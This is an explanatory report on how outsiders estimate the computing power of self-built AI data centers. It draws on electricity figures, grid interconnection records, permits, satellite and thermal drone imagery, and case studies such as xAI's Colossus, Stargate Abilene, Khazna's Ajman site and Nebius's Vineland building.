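# Observing self-built AI data centers through power demand, permits and satellite imagery

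## Why company-owned AI data centers are hard to see from outside

An AI data center is one or more buildings that house the computers companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. These computers depend on accelerators, which are chips specialized for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Engineers network many accelerators into a cluster to work on one job, and the biggest sites hold hundreds of thousands of accelerators. A company's supply of accelerators limits the size of the models it can train and the number of users it can serve, so governments, researchers and investors want to know how many each company has.

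Companies rarely publish how much computing power their data centers have. Some AI developers rent computing power from a cloud company, which has its own record of what it supplied. When a developer builds and owns its data centers, no second company has such a record. Outsiders therefore estimate computing power from a site's electricity supply, the equipment that needs permits, and the cooling machinery visible in satellite images. Much of this work comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose public database, *AI data centers*, covers 96 sites.

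### What the buildings contain

Accelerators sit in servers with ordinary processors, memory and networking hardware, and the servers sit in racks. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 accelerators in a cabinet slightly over two meters tall. Its processors use more than 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 American homes, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A rack in a data center that does no AI work commonly uses about 10 kilowatts. Engineers accept the density because accelerators exchange data faster when they are close together.

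Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, and fans alone cannot remove heat fast enough from racks this dense. Liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the accelerators and passes its heat to water, which carries it out of the computer rooms. Outside, the operator usually gets rid of the heat with either a cooling tower, which evaporates some of the water, or an air-cooled chiller, which works like a refrigerator and has large fans that pull outside air over its coils.

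The rest of the site is mostly electrical equipment. A substation connects it to the grid, and rows of backup generators, usually diesel, supply power during outages. Some sites also have gas turbines for behind-the-meter power, which is electricity generated at or beside the site for its own use without passing through the utility's meter.

### Owning, leasing and renting

The building, the accelerators and the AI work in a data center can belong to three different companies. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe is building the campus, Oracle owns the accelerators and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI therefore treats the company that owns the accelerators as the site's "owner", even if another company owns the building.

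In a self-built data center, one company fills all these roles. Elon Musk's AI company xAI built Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, for its own models. SpaceX has since acquired xAI and now rents some of the capacity to other AI companies. Leasing is an intermediate case, in which the company rents the building but buys the machines. Oracle works this way. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its estimates of chip ownership, Oracle told investors that the "vast majority" of its capital spending goes on computing equipment rather than land and facilities.

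In the cloud arrangement, a tenant uses accelerators in a data center that another company owns. The company that supplies the computing power is called a compute provider. OpenAI and Anthropic are mostly tenants. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as the main providers for OpenAI, and Amazon and Google for Anthropic. Both developers reportedly want to invest in their own computing hardware.

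Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the world's AI computing power is strictly self-built. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But these companies rent accelerators to AI developers, train their own models and run products such as advertising systems, and Epoch AI cannot tell which use is largest. Joint ventures are also hard to classify. Outside investors share ownership of some of xAI's data centers and will share ownership of Hyperion, a site Meta is building in Louisiana.

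### The compute provider as intermediary

A separate compute provider can be useful to a government in the way a bank is. Rules against money laundering make banks keep records, verify identities and act on suspicious transfers, so the state does not have to watch every account itself. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed treating compute providers similarly, and gave them four roles:

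- As a securer, the provider protects the developer's models and data from theft.
- As a record keeper, it retains information on who used how much computing power.
- As a verifier, it checks who the customer is and whether the customer's activity matches what the customer has reported.
- As an enforcer, it restricts or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules.

Record keeping requires the least from a provider, because providers already log usage for billing. Heim and colleagues concluded that billing information and basic technical data would probably let a provider distinguish a customer who is training a large model from one who is running a finished model for users. The provider could also add up the operations the job used, and could do both without reading the customer's code. To check what data went into the training, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, it would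 need direct access to that code and data.

None of this information is public, and the proposal would not change that. The proposal is useful because a regulator with legal authority could request the information from a company other than the one under examination.

That second condition fails when a company owns its cluster. Its engineers still log their jobs, presumably in more detail than a cloud invoice would show, but the company doesn't bill anyone for the usage, so there is no customer to dispute an error. Heim and colleagues named Meta as a company that supplies computing power mainly to itself, and said that such a company must not avoid the rules by classifying its usage as internal or failing to identify itself as a customer.

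Without that principle, any duty placed on compute providers would reward developers for building their own sites. But the principle restores only part of the oversight an outside provider could give. A company can secure its own models and keep its own records, but verifying its own reports is still self-reporting, and the proposal was meant to address the concern that self-reporting by AI companies may be unreliable. It is also hard to picture a company enforcing a rule by cutting off its own access to compute.

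Who operates a data center also matters across borders. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that US companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment. They see those operators as a way for the US government to regulate accelerators already installed abroad. When the operator is also the AI developer, a government can still regulate the company, but it has no third party to ask for information.

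### Which records go and which stay

| Record | Capacity rented from a compute provider | Self-built data center |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage | Provider and tenant each hold a copy | Internal logs only |
| Cloud contract | Two parties hold it | None, unless the owner rents capacity out |
| Building lease | A landlord may hold one | None |
| Sale of accelerators | Seller and provider hold it | Seller holds it; for own-design chips, only the design and manufacturing partners |
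| Grid connection | Utility or grid operator holds it | Unchanged |
| Air, water and building permits | Public authorities hold them | Unchanged |
| Land, buildings and cooling equipment | Mostly visible from above | Unchanged |
| Securities filings | Provider and tenant file, if listed | Owner files, if listed |

Nvidia sells accelerators to many buyers and does not publish what each of them bought. It has told investors that it shipped four million accelerators of its Hopper generation and three million of the next generation, Blackwell, through October 2025, excluding China. It has also told them that its largest four or five customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. To estimate each buyer's share, Epoch AI divides the total using analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending.

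Google designs its own TPUs and does not disclose how many it has. In its *Methodology* for estimating chip sales, Epoch AI infers the number from the revenue of Broadcom, the chip company that turns Google's designs into finished parts and places the manufacturing orders. Epoch AI takes Broadcom's statements about its AI revenue, estimates Google's share, and divides that share by a price per TPU based on production costs and Broadcom's probable profit margin. Each step adds error, and the method gets harder as Broadcom gains customers, because the revenue has to be divided among more buyers. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) counts six major customers, including OpenAI. The missing TPU count is a large gap to fill by inference, since Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI attributes that lead to Google's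 TPUs.

A data center's physical site can be observed no matter who owns it. Stargate Abilene, for example, covers 875 acres and had around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025. To get grid power for a site like this, a company has to file an interconnection request, which is an application to connect a large new load. In the United States, it also normally needs an air permit for its diesel generators and any gas turbines, because they pollute the air.

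Some data centers leave fewer visible traces than others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database notes that some local governments put no permits online, and that Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check because permits and company publications are not enough by themselves.

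Most securities filings give little detail about AI data centers. The big cloud companies report their total capital spending without separating out AI, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes the same gap in their reporting of revenue and profit. SpaceX was more specific when it prepared to go public. It disclosed the price at which it rents capacity to Anthropic, as Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public* reported, and gave the number of accelerators and megawatts for Colossus 2.

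How much outsiders can work out about a company's computing power depends on more than whether it owns its data centers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated the computing power that five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents (the performance of one Nvidia H100 accelerator). The 90% range for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, was 551,000 to 700,000, the narrowest of the five, even though the company owned most of what it used. Google DeepMind's was about 1.0 million to 2.5 million. SpaceXAI had a few large sites that outsiders could measure one by one, whereas outsiders can't see how Google divides its enormous computing fleet among its AI laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers. The hardest case is a company that owns its data centers, designs its own accelerators and has many uses for them.

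### What "one gigawatt" can mean

Most outside estimates start from electricity, and public statements about electricity mix up several quantities. IT power is the electrical capacity that serves the computing equipment alone: servers, network and storage. Facility power adds cooling, power conversion, lighting and other overheads. Dividing the second by the first gives the peak PUE:

peak PUE = facility power ÷ IT power

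Ordinary PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of a facility's total energy use to the energy used by its IT equipment over a period of time. It tends to be a little lower than peak PUE, the same ratio for peak power, because the peak figure has to allow for the hottest days, when cooling uses the most power. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. At one stage of Stargate Abilene's construction, it estimated 206 megawatts (MW) of IT power and 288 MW of facility power, a ratio of 1.4.

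A second distinction is between planned, installed and drawn power. Planned power is what a project has requested or announced, installed power is what its equipment can support today, and drawn power is what it consumes at a given moment.

Suppose a company announces a one-gigawatt data center with a peak PUE of 1.4, plans four equal stages, and has finished the first. If the gigawatt (1,000 MW) is IT power, the completed site will need 1,400 MW in total. If it is facility power, the completed site will have 1,000 ÷ 1.4, or about 714 MW, for its computers. In that case, the finished stage has 250 MW of facility power, including 179 MW of IT power. Average consumption typically runs at 60–80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI, so the site would now draw roughly 150 to 200 MW. Figures for the same "one-gigawatt data center" can therefore range from 150 to 1,400 MW, a factor of about nine.

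In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images suggested about 350 MW of cooling at Colossus 2, which was supposed to have reached a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts installed IT power at 239 MW that month, 490 MW in April and 946 MW in June, and projects 1,531 MW for early 2027.

SpaceX's filing uses another measure, giving the first cluster about 210 MW of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean the servers alone. Multiplying that by 1.14, Epoch AI's usual allowance for the rest of the computing equipment, gives the 239 MW. Specialists also sometimes confuse capacity with power use. The summary page of Epoch AI's database describes Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, as "drawing" 1,037 MW, but that figure is the site's IT power capacity.

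### Four questions about a site

The physical traces of a data center are mainly evidence of where it is and how large it is. They provide little evidence of who uses it or for what, which a compute provider's records would show most directly.

Epoch AI's database has a street address for 82 of its 96 sites and an estimate of IT power for all of them, though many of those estimates are based on counts of cooling units. It lists an owner of the accelerators for 86 sites and a user for 71, and marks each name as confident, likely or speculative. It has no column for purpose. A cluster that is training a new model can have the same kind of building and chillers as one that is answering users' questions.

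## Finding and identifying AI data centers in satellite images

Satellite images are more useful for tracking the growth of a known data center than for finding an unknown one. Finding a site, identifying it as an AI data center and tracking its construction are separate tasks that require different images. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images well suited to tracking construction, which changes a large area of ground over many months. It doubts that they can be used to find unknown sites, because the buildings may look too generic to pick out. Analysts usually start with a written lead and then use images to locate the site.

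### From a news report to a building

Epoch AI finds leads on data centers in company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. For example, it learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. It then read that some of them were in Madison County, but it still had the whole county to search.

Searching 1,000 square kilometers in detailed commercial images would cost at least $15,000, based on the Federation of American Scientists' estimate of roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. It therefore makes sense to start with free images from the European Space Agency's (ESA) Sentinel-2 satellites. According to Epoch AI, a new low-resolution image of a site is available about every three days, although clouds can hide the ground.

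Each pixel in Sentinel-2's free images covers 10 by 10 meters. One of the main buildings at Stargate Abilene would fill about 450 pixels, and the whole campus about 35,000. The cooling tower fans at a Google data center in Omaha are 5.5 meters across, which is smaller than one pixel. The images can therefore show large areas of cleared land and big new buildings, but they can't show what equipment stands beside the buildings.

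In Madison County, Epoch AI noticed a large area of freshly cleared land in Google Earth satellite images, with buildings that could be data centers. It confirmed the discovery by matching them to an Amazon data center it had already identified in Indiana. This worked because Amazon reuses its designs and news reports had already named the company. A data center with a new design, in a county no reporter had mentioned, would be much harder to identify.

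Once analysts have the location, they need images that show equipment. The Federation of American Scientists recommends a resolution of 50 centimeters per pixel or better for the main features, and Epoch AI finds 30 centimeters or better helpful for counting fans. At 30 centimeters, the Omaha fan is about 18 pixels wide. Epoch AI buys existing images from satellite operators such as Airbus and Vantor and can order new ones. A recent detailed image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars. Google Earth has free detailed images, but users can't choose their dates.

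If Epoch AI can't find a site in published images, it uses AI tools to look for documents, such as permits, that give a more precise address. A search for one site can also turn up others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

### Telling a data center from a warehouse

The main building of a data center is usually a large rectangle with a flat, pale roof, but so are many warehouses and factories. Epoch AI looks for a combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and a substation. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

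Cooling equipment is the most useful of these signs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify international AI agreements, calls it the key feature that separates data centers from other buildings. The equipment usually stands on the roof or on the ground beside the walls. Cooling towers look like rectangular blocks with a few large circular fans on top. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with many smaller fans in a grid, such as the 24 on each unit at Stargate Abilene. Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors, where satellites can't see them. Analysts also use the number and size of the fans to estimate a site's power.

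Backup generators appear as narrow rectangles in evenly spaced rows along the sides of the building. Unlike chillers, they have no fans on top, but their exhaust stacks may be visible. A substation in the United States is usually an open gray lot with steel frames, cables and the large boxes that house transformers. A switchyard looks similar but generally has no transformers, because it redirects power without changing the voltage.

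Substations look different in some other countries. In China, a rectangular building often covers the substation, leaving the cables coming out of it as the visible clue. Operators in the United Arab Emirates may put theirs indoors to protect the equipment from the heat. Fans and chillers also vary between companies and countries. The Federation of American Scientists based its descriptions mainly on American sites, so analysts who rely on them are more likely to miss or misread sites elsewhere.

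xAI's first Colossus data center, in Memphis, shows why the combination matters. The Federation says that the main building might not be recognizable on its own. Around it, however, are three substations, rows of generators, and both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. There was also an independent check on the substations, because the local utility had published a Google Earth image with two of their locations marked. Without a check like that, a nearby substation can mislead, since it may supply a different facility.

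Some sites lack one of the signs. Amazon's standard buildings, for example, have no obvious external fans, so analysts have to rely on the generators, the substation and the familiar shape. A more basic problem is that a data center that does no AI work can show all three signs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says analysts are unlikely to be able to distinguish AI data centers from others using satellite images. Heavy external cooling suggests densely packed machines, but a bitcoin mine also runs power-hungry machines around the clock. Analysts generally also need documents or company statements to establish that the machines are accelerators.

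### Following the construction

The Federation of American Scientists divides construction into eight stages that analysts can use to judge progress:

1. clearing the site
2. planning the data halls
3. laying foundations
4. putting up the steel frame
5. roofing
6. cladding the outside walls
7. installing cooling equipment and substations
8. commissioning, when engineers test the systems and bring them into service

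Satellite images show more of a data center's layout during the short period before the roof goes on than after the building is finished. The foundations may show where the rows of racks will stand, and an analyst could use them to estimate how many there will be. Commissioning happens largely inside the building, so much less of it is visible.

Epoch AI dates the start of construction from the first visible clearing or building work, or from a local permit. It assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment still isn't there after 150 days, Epoch AI postpones the date until it has evidence of both. Detailed images are available only at irregular intervals, so the first image to show a milestone may come well after the event.

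The edge of the cleared land also shows the approximate size of a campus. Epoch AI traced it in free Sentinel-2 images and measured 0.39 square kilometers for Colossus, 3.5 for Stargate Abilene and 11 for Meta's Hyperion. The Abilene figure matches the acreage reported in the real estate press. A construction partner had described Hyperion as five miles by one, or about 13 square kilometers, but the images showed a piece missing from the western edge. Land area is a poor measure of computing power, though. At Abilene, the eight buildings for computing equipment will cover only about a tenth of the site.

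Land clearing predicts whether a company will build better than it predicts when the company will finish. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) reports that owners had cancelled only one project, a solar farm, among the 136 gigawatts of projects where SynMax had identified clearing. SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, tracks power plants as well as data centers, so the low cancellation rate may not hold for data centers alone. It also found that the wait between clearing and the first structure can be very long. Work can stop later too, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in January 2025. Epoch AI took the pause as a sign that the phase would take longer than planned.

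### Checking the owner's announcements at Ajman

Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced in October 2024 that it was building the region's largest data center in Ajman. It planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each, for a total of 100 MW. The Federation of American Scientists compared eight free images of the site, taken from May 2024 to November 2025, with the company's announcements.

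| Date of image | What the image shows | What Khazna announced |
|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2024 | Two fenced construction yards and temporary storage units | Nothing yet about this location |
| October 14, 2024 | Outline of the site and disturbed ground | October 15: it had "broken ground" and would be operational by the third quarter of 2025 |
| November 16, 2024 | Early work on a paved road | |
| April 3, 2025 | Incomplete foundations, with bare ground to the east | April 21: the "steel structures" were complete, and the first phase was due in December 2026 |
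| May 28 and June 10, 2025 | Pale slabs, probably concrete, over a dark foundation layer | |
| August 22, 2025 | Metal framing, but exposed foundations at the eastern end | |
| November 13, 2025 | Significant progress on the roof | |

The October announcement was accurate. The Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed that work had started, even at 10 meters per pixel. The detailed image a month later was still useful because it showed that a dark line on the ground was the beginning of a road.

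The Federation disputes Khazna's April claim about the steel, arguing that a building without complete foundations on April 3 could not have had a finished steel frame by April 21. The August image is stronger evidence because it shows that part of the building still had no frame four months after the announcement, which rules out the possibility that builders finished it in those 18 days. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but if the phrase meant the metal framing in the images, the claim was wrong by at least four months.

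The original schedule was also doubtful from the start, because Khazna had promised operation within a year of breaking ground and most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Its April announcement moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, which the Federation found much more realistic. Anyone with an internet connection could have made these comparisons, but only if they already knew where to look.

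### Thermal images and drones

An ordinary photograph can show that chillers are installed, but it usually can't show whether they are running. A thermal camera detects infrared radiation, so equipment giving off heat looks warmer than idle equipment. Thermal images can therefore give a rough indication of whether the site is drawing power.

Drones are currently the most practical way to get such images. SynMax charges $1,000 for a thermal drone visit, including footage and an analysis. SynMax's *Beyond the Visual* (2026) describes a flight over a campus in Red Oak, Texas, that found two 52 MW buildings running and two more complete but idle. An industry database still listed one of the running buildings as under construction. SynMax is describing a service it sells, so its account needs independent testing.

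Several groups examined a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, that the developer DataOne is building for Nebius, a cloud company that owns the accelerators and has a contract to serve Microsoft. The first building has a capacity of 50 MW. SynMax flew a thermal drone over the site on March 9, 2026, and reported that the cooling equipment on the finished building was "uniformly cold". It found no heat on a second flight on June 3. In *Still Cold* (2026), SynMax called this "a definitive finding" and said that any model that counted the building as live was wrong. SynMax described a third flight, on June 25, in *The Weekly Vulcan Report (Clone)* (2026). Parts of the roof were then warm, and about 25 of the 62 generators in a yard 500 meters away were running.

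Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) counted chillers and reached a different conclusion about the spring. Their report for the research company SemiAnalysis, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, estimated that the first 25 MW was ready around October 2025 and the full 50 MW in January or February 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* also says the building became operational around early 2026, but it relied partly on SemiAnalysis, so it isn't independent confirmation. According to Cleanview's *Nebius Vineland*, Nebius told investors that it had delivered the first two portions of capacity under the Microsoft contract in November and February.

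In August, the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight flew its own thermal drone at the site. *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law’* reported at least 45 of the 62 generators running. This independently supports SynMax's claim that thermal drones can distinguish running generators from idle ones, which two groups have now done at the same site.

The two flights that found nothing look less reliable. Floodlight obtained maintenance logs that suggest the first generators started running in October, months before the first flight. On March 10, the day after that flight, county inspectors issued a notice for excessive noise at night, according to a lawsuit described by Government Technology. The developers blamed the noise on construction. SynMax did not mention the generator yard in its reports on the two flights.

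This evidence does not prove that the building was doing much computing in March. Generators can supply construction work or tests, and Nebius could have delivered machines that Microsoft was hardly using. In that case the chiller counts and the cold roof would be consistent, because chiller counts indicate how much power is installed and roof temperature indicates how much is being drawn. A cold roof is good evidence that a data center is not running near full capacity, but much weaker evidence that nothing is on, because a lightly loaded building can leave most of its cooling units idle. Even on June 25, SynMax saw warm sections beside cool ones.

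*Still Cold* also claims that a data center operating at 50 MW gives off 50 to 170 MW of heat, depending on its PUE. The upper figure would require a PUE of 3.4, far above the 1.4 that Epoch AI assumes for this site. Sunlight also warms roofs and pipes, so analysts have to separate that heat from what the machines give off.

SynMax also claims, based on its monitoring, that about 40% of AI data center construction sites may be running late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies deny it. The Vineland case isn't enough to settle the question, because it is a single site and SynMax's readings there are disputed.

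Drones also cover few places, and a pilot has to get close enough to fly. SynMax makes one or two thermal flights a week, and each records the site only at that moment. Floodlight rented a thermal camera for every flight until it bought one, which it described as a significant expense for a newsroom of its size.

Thermal satellites could image sites where nobody can fly a drone. The British company SatVu promised in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (January 2026) that its images, at 3.5 meters per pixel, would reveal when a data center goes live, often "days or weeks before public announcements". SatVu had no working satellite at the time. Its first stopped serving customers in December 2023, according to ESA, and its second launched in March 2026, according to Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer*. The January page illustrates its claims with a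 bitcoin mine in Texas, and the new satellite's first published images, in SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), show two oil refineries and a gas plant. Clouds block thermal infrared much as they block visible light, although SatVu says its monitoring works regardless of weather. The Federation of American Scientists expects 3.5-meter images to show useful heat patterns at data centers, but leaves testing this to future research.

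### Automating the search

Software can already do part of the search, because large construction projects change the ground in similar ways. *Smartflow* (2025) describes a deep-learning model that detects heavy construction over wide areas. The system first aligns images of the same place from several satellites, including Sentinel-2 and Landsat, and uses quality data to remove unsuitable ones. The model then compares images from the beginning, middle and end of the series and draws a boundary around each construction site it finds. Its targets include large industrial and commercial buildings, but not single-family homes, sports fields or roads. In examples from Jacksonville, Florida, and Christchurch, New Zealand, it also detected land clearing, the stage Epoch AI noticed in Madison County.

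Labeled data for this work is also available to other researchers. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a program called SMART that produced a dataset of heavy construction sites. *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) used it with Sentinel-2 images. But a detector of heavy construction will also flag warehouses, factories and shopping centers, so someone still has to look for chillers, generators and a substation in more detailed images. SemiAnalysis says it has a model trained on hundreds of thousands of satellite images, but it sells the results and hasn't published the method. The Federation of American Scientists described automated detection of data centers as still mostly conceptual.

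Residents and campaigners can use a simpler tool. *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026), from the advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform, presents scripts that download Sentinel-2 images of the same place from two dates, typically a year apart. The user enters the coordinates and the size of the area, the scripts search a 30-day window for an image with little cloud, and the user compares the two images by eye. This makes it easy to document change at a known site, but users have to find the site by other means.

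Automated monitoring can also miss a site that is under construction. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the smallest data center that satellites can reliably detect at around 10 MW. Yet SynMax initially reported no clearing at a 40 MW project near Glasgow, Scotland, where builders had cleared the land in January 2026. The project covered much less ground than most data centers of its capacity, so the early work fell below SynMax's detection threshold. The company corrected the error in its June report after reviewing its image archive more fully.

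## Grid connection requests and utility records

When a large customer joins the grid, the company and the utility create records that include how many megawatts the utility has agreed to supply. A satellite image can show that a data center has a substation, but it can't show this number. According to Epoch AI, even sites that start on their own gas turbines almost always connect to the grid eventually, so nearly every large data center will have such records. Most of them stay private, and the public ones often contain a different number from the one an analyst needs.

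### From request to operation

A company that wants grid power files an interconnection request with the local utility, stating the location, how many megawatts it wants and when. Engineers at the utility or the regional grid operator then study whether the existing lines and transformers can carry the extra load without causing outages for other customers, and identify any upgrades the grid needs. Fortune (2025) reported that Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the utility owned by the city of Memphis, is legally required to study each request.

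If the project goes ahead, the company signs a service agreement with the utility that covers the amount and price of power. Builders put up a substation to lower the voltage to a level the site can use. The utility or grid operator then approves energization, meaning power may start to flow. A meter records how much the site draws.

| Step | Document | Number it contains | What outsiders usually get |
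|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Interconnection request | Requested megawatts and target date | Regional totals from the grid operator |
| Study | Impact study | Megawatts the grid can support, and the upgrades needed | Sometimes a short summary from the utility |
| Service agreement | Contract with the utility | Contracted megawatts, price and conditions | News that a regulator or board approved it, often without the terms |
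| Substation | Engineering plans | Transformer capacity | The equipment itself, in satellite images |
| Energization | Approval to energize | Megawatts the site may now take | Regional totals |
| Operation | Meter readings and bills | Drawn megawatts and total energy | Very little |

Requested and contracted megawatts are both planned power, but a contract is much stronger evidence than a request that the company will build. Energized megawatts are the most a site is allowed to draw from the grid today, and it may draw far less.

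None of these figures includes behind-the-meter power. In May 2026, Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* listed about 1.3 gigawatts of on-site generation and no utility power for xAI's Colossus 2. An analyst relying on grid records alone would have missed one of the largest AI data centers in the United States.

### Why the Texas queue overstates demand

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, regularly publishes breakdowns of its queue, or list of pending requests, for large loads, which it defines as 75 MW or more. The queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. ERCOT's chief executive told a Texas Senate committee that it had reached about 474 GW by June 2026, roughly 90% of it for data centers (full breakdown in Vegas (2026),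 *ERCOT Update*). The highest total demand ever recorded on ERCOT's grid is 85.5 GW, set in August 2023, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance*.

Texas will not build data centers that use five times its record demand. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives the stages that projects had reached in April 2026, when the total was 445.8 GW:

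| Stage | GW | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Studies under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Study requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to energize, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Observed in operation | 5.9 | 1.3% |

A developer can file a connection request before it has financing, a finished design or a customer. It can also file requests with several utilities for the same project and build wherever power is available first. Two developers competing for one AI company's business may each request a gigawatt, though at most one of them will need it. ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy, grid regulators are close* (2026) reported that ERCOT itself disavowed the forecasts made by adding up such requests and blamed the influx of data centers for making them wrong.

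The bottom row of the table is much better evidence, but it also needs careful interpretation. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) explains that the figure for loads in operation sums each site's highest observed consumption, even if the sites peaked in different months. The update also reports that sites with approval to energize 9,042 MW had individual peaks totaling 3,883 MW in one month, or 43% of the approved amount, and that their highest combined draw at any moment was 3,801 MW. ERCOT published this in March 2026 but labeled the month March 2025, so either the measurement was a year old or the label is a misprint. The totals also include bitcoin mines and factories, so they can't be read as AI capacity.

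In June 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved a stricter process called Batch Zero, in which ERCOT studies many projects together. To be eligible, projects generally needed a qualifying earlier study and a computer model of how their equipment would behave on the grid. By Vegas's preliminary count in late July, about 205 GW was eligible. Another 315 projects, with about 274 GW, had no qualifying study, and 47 projects, with about 20 GW, had not submitted a model. Developers whose projects still need a capacity allocation must post financial security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million per gigawatt.

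Those conditions remove many weak projects, but 205 GW is still more than twice the state's record demand. The study's results, due in April 2027, will give each of these projects a yearly allocation for 2028 to 2032, which should be a better guide to what the grid can supply. Signed contracts offer another check. The utility AEP Texas reported 41 GW of contracted additions through 2030, 88% of them for data centers and crypto mines, according to Data Center Frontier. Its parent company warned that the timing depends on whether resources are available.

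The queue also leaves some projects out. ERCOT's April snapshot of loads between 25 and 75 MW contained 157 data centers and crypto mines totaling about 8.8 GW. A company that spread its accelerators over several sites of this size would not appear in the large-load figures.

### What MLGW disclosed about Colossus

The first Colossus data center in Memphis is unusually well documented. xAI moved into a former appliance factory, which the grid could initially supply with 8 MW, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Utility firm MLGW defends support of xAI data center in Memphis, Tennessee*. MLGW, the local utility, planned to raise this to 50 MW, and xAI promised to spend $24 million on a new substation for another 150 MW.

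The request also needed approval from the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned power company that supplies MLGW. That gave opponents a chance to object, and in July 2024 four local and environmental groups wrote to the board about the request for more than 100 MW of firm power. The subject line of their letter, the Memphis coalition's *Memphis community opposition to TVA and MLGW request to provide 150 MW* (2024), included the size of the request months before the new substation was in use.

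MLGW's *2025 xAI Update* (2025) later reported that the site was receiving 150 MW, with 8 MW from the old substation and 142 MW from the new one. The update did not mention the planned upgrade to 50 MW. xAI had requested another 150 MW, and MLGW and TVA had finished studying the request. A second new substation was under construction at xAI's expense. The TVA board had not yet decided whether to supply the additional power. If it agreed, MLGW expected to deliver the full 300 MW by December 2025.

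This short public document covers almost every step from request to energization. It also mentions an agreement that requires xAI to use less grid power when demand is high, so even the contracted 150 MW was not always available.

The second new substation is probably the third of the three that the Federation of American Scientists identified around the building. Cleanview judged from satellite images that it was complete, and therefore credited the site with 300 MW of grid power in May 2026. The images show that the equipment is there, but the 150 MW figure comes from MLGW's earlier statement about what the substation was for. Without that statement, an analyst would have to estimate the capacity from the number and size of the transformers. That gives an upper limit at best, because utilities often install spare transformer capacity in case one unit fails.

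One report also counts against the 300 MW figure. In August 2026 the Memphis Commercial Appeal reported that MLGW was supplying less than 160 MW to xAI's two Memphis campuses combined, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). This would fit 150 MW at the first site and a small ordinary connection at the second. It would also fit a site that had 300 MW available and was using about half of it, since "supplying" could mean either the power available or the power used. Until MLGW or TVA confirms that the second 150 MW is flowing, 150 MW is the safer figure for energized power.

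Electricity bills provide a third kind of evidence. Hardiman's report for The Daily Memphian, *From partial records to massive bills*, uses copies of xAI's MLGW bills to show that the company spent more than $50 million on electricity in 2025, or about $4.5 million a month. Usage rose in April, when xAI appeared to connect fully to the new substation. A satellite image could have shown the finished substation, but not that xAI had started using it.

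Estimating power use from the dollar amount of a bill requires assuming an electricity price. If xAI had drawn 150 MW every hour of the year, bills of $4.5 million a month would come to about 4.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. At an assumed price of 6 cents, the same bills would mean an average draw of about 100 MW. Industrial bills normally list the energy used and the highest demand, so someone with the complete bills wouldn't need to assume a price.

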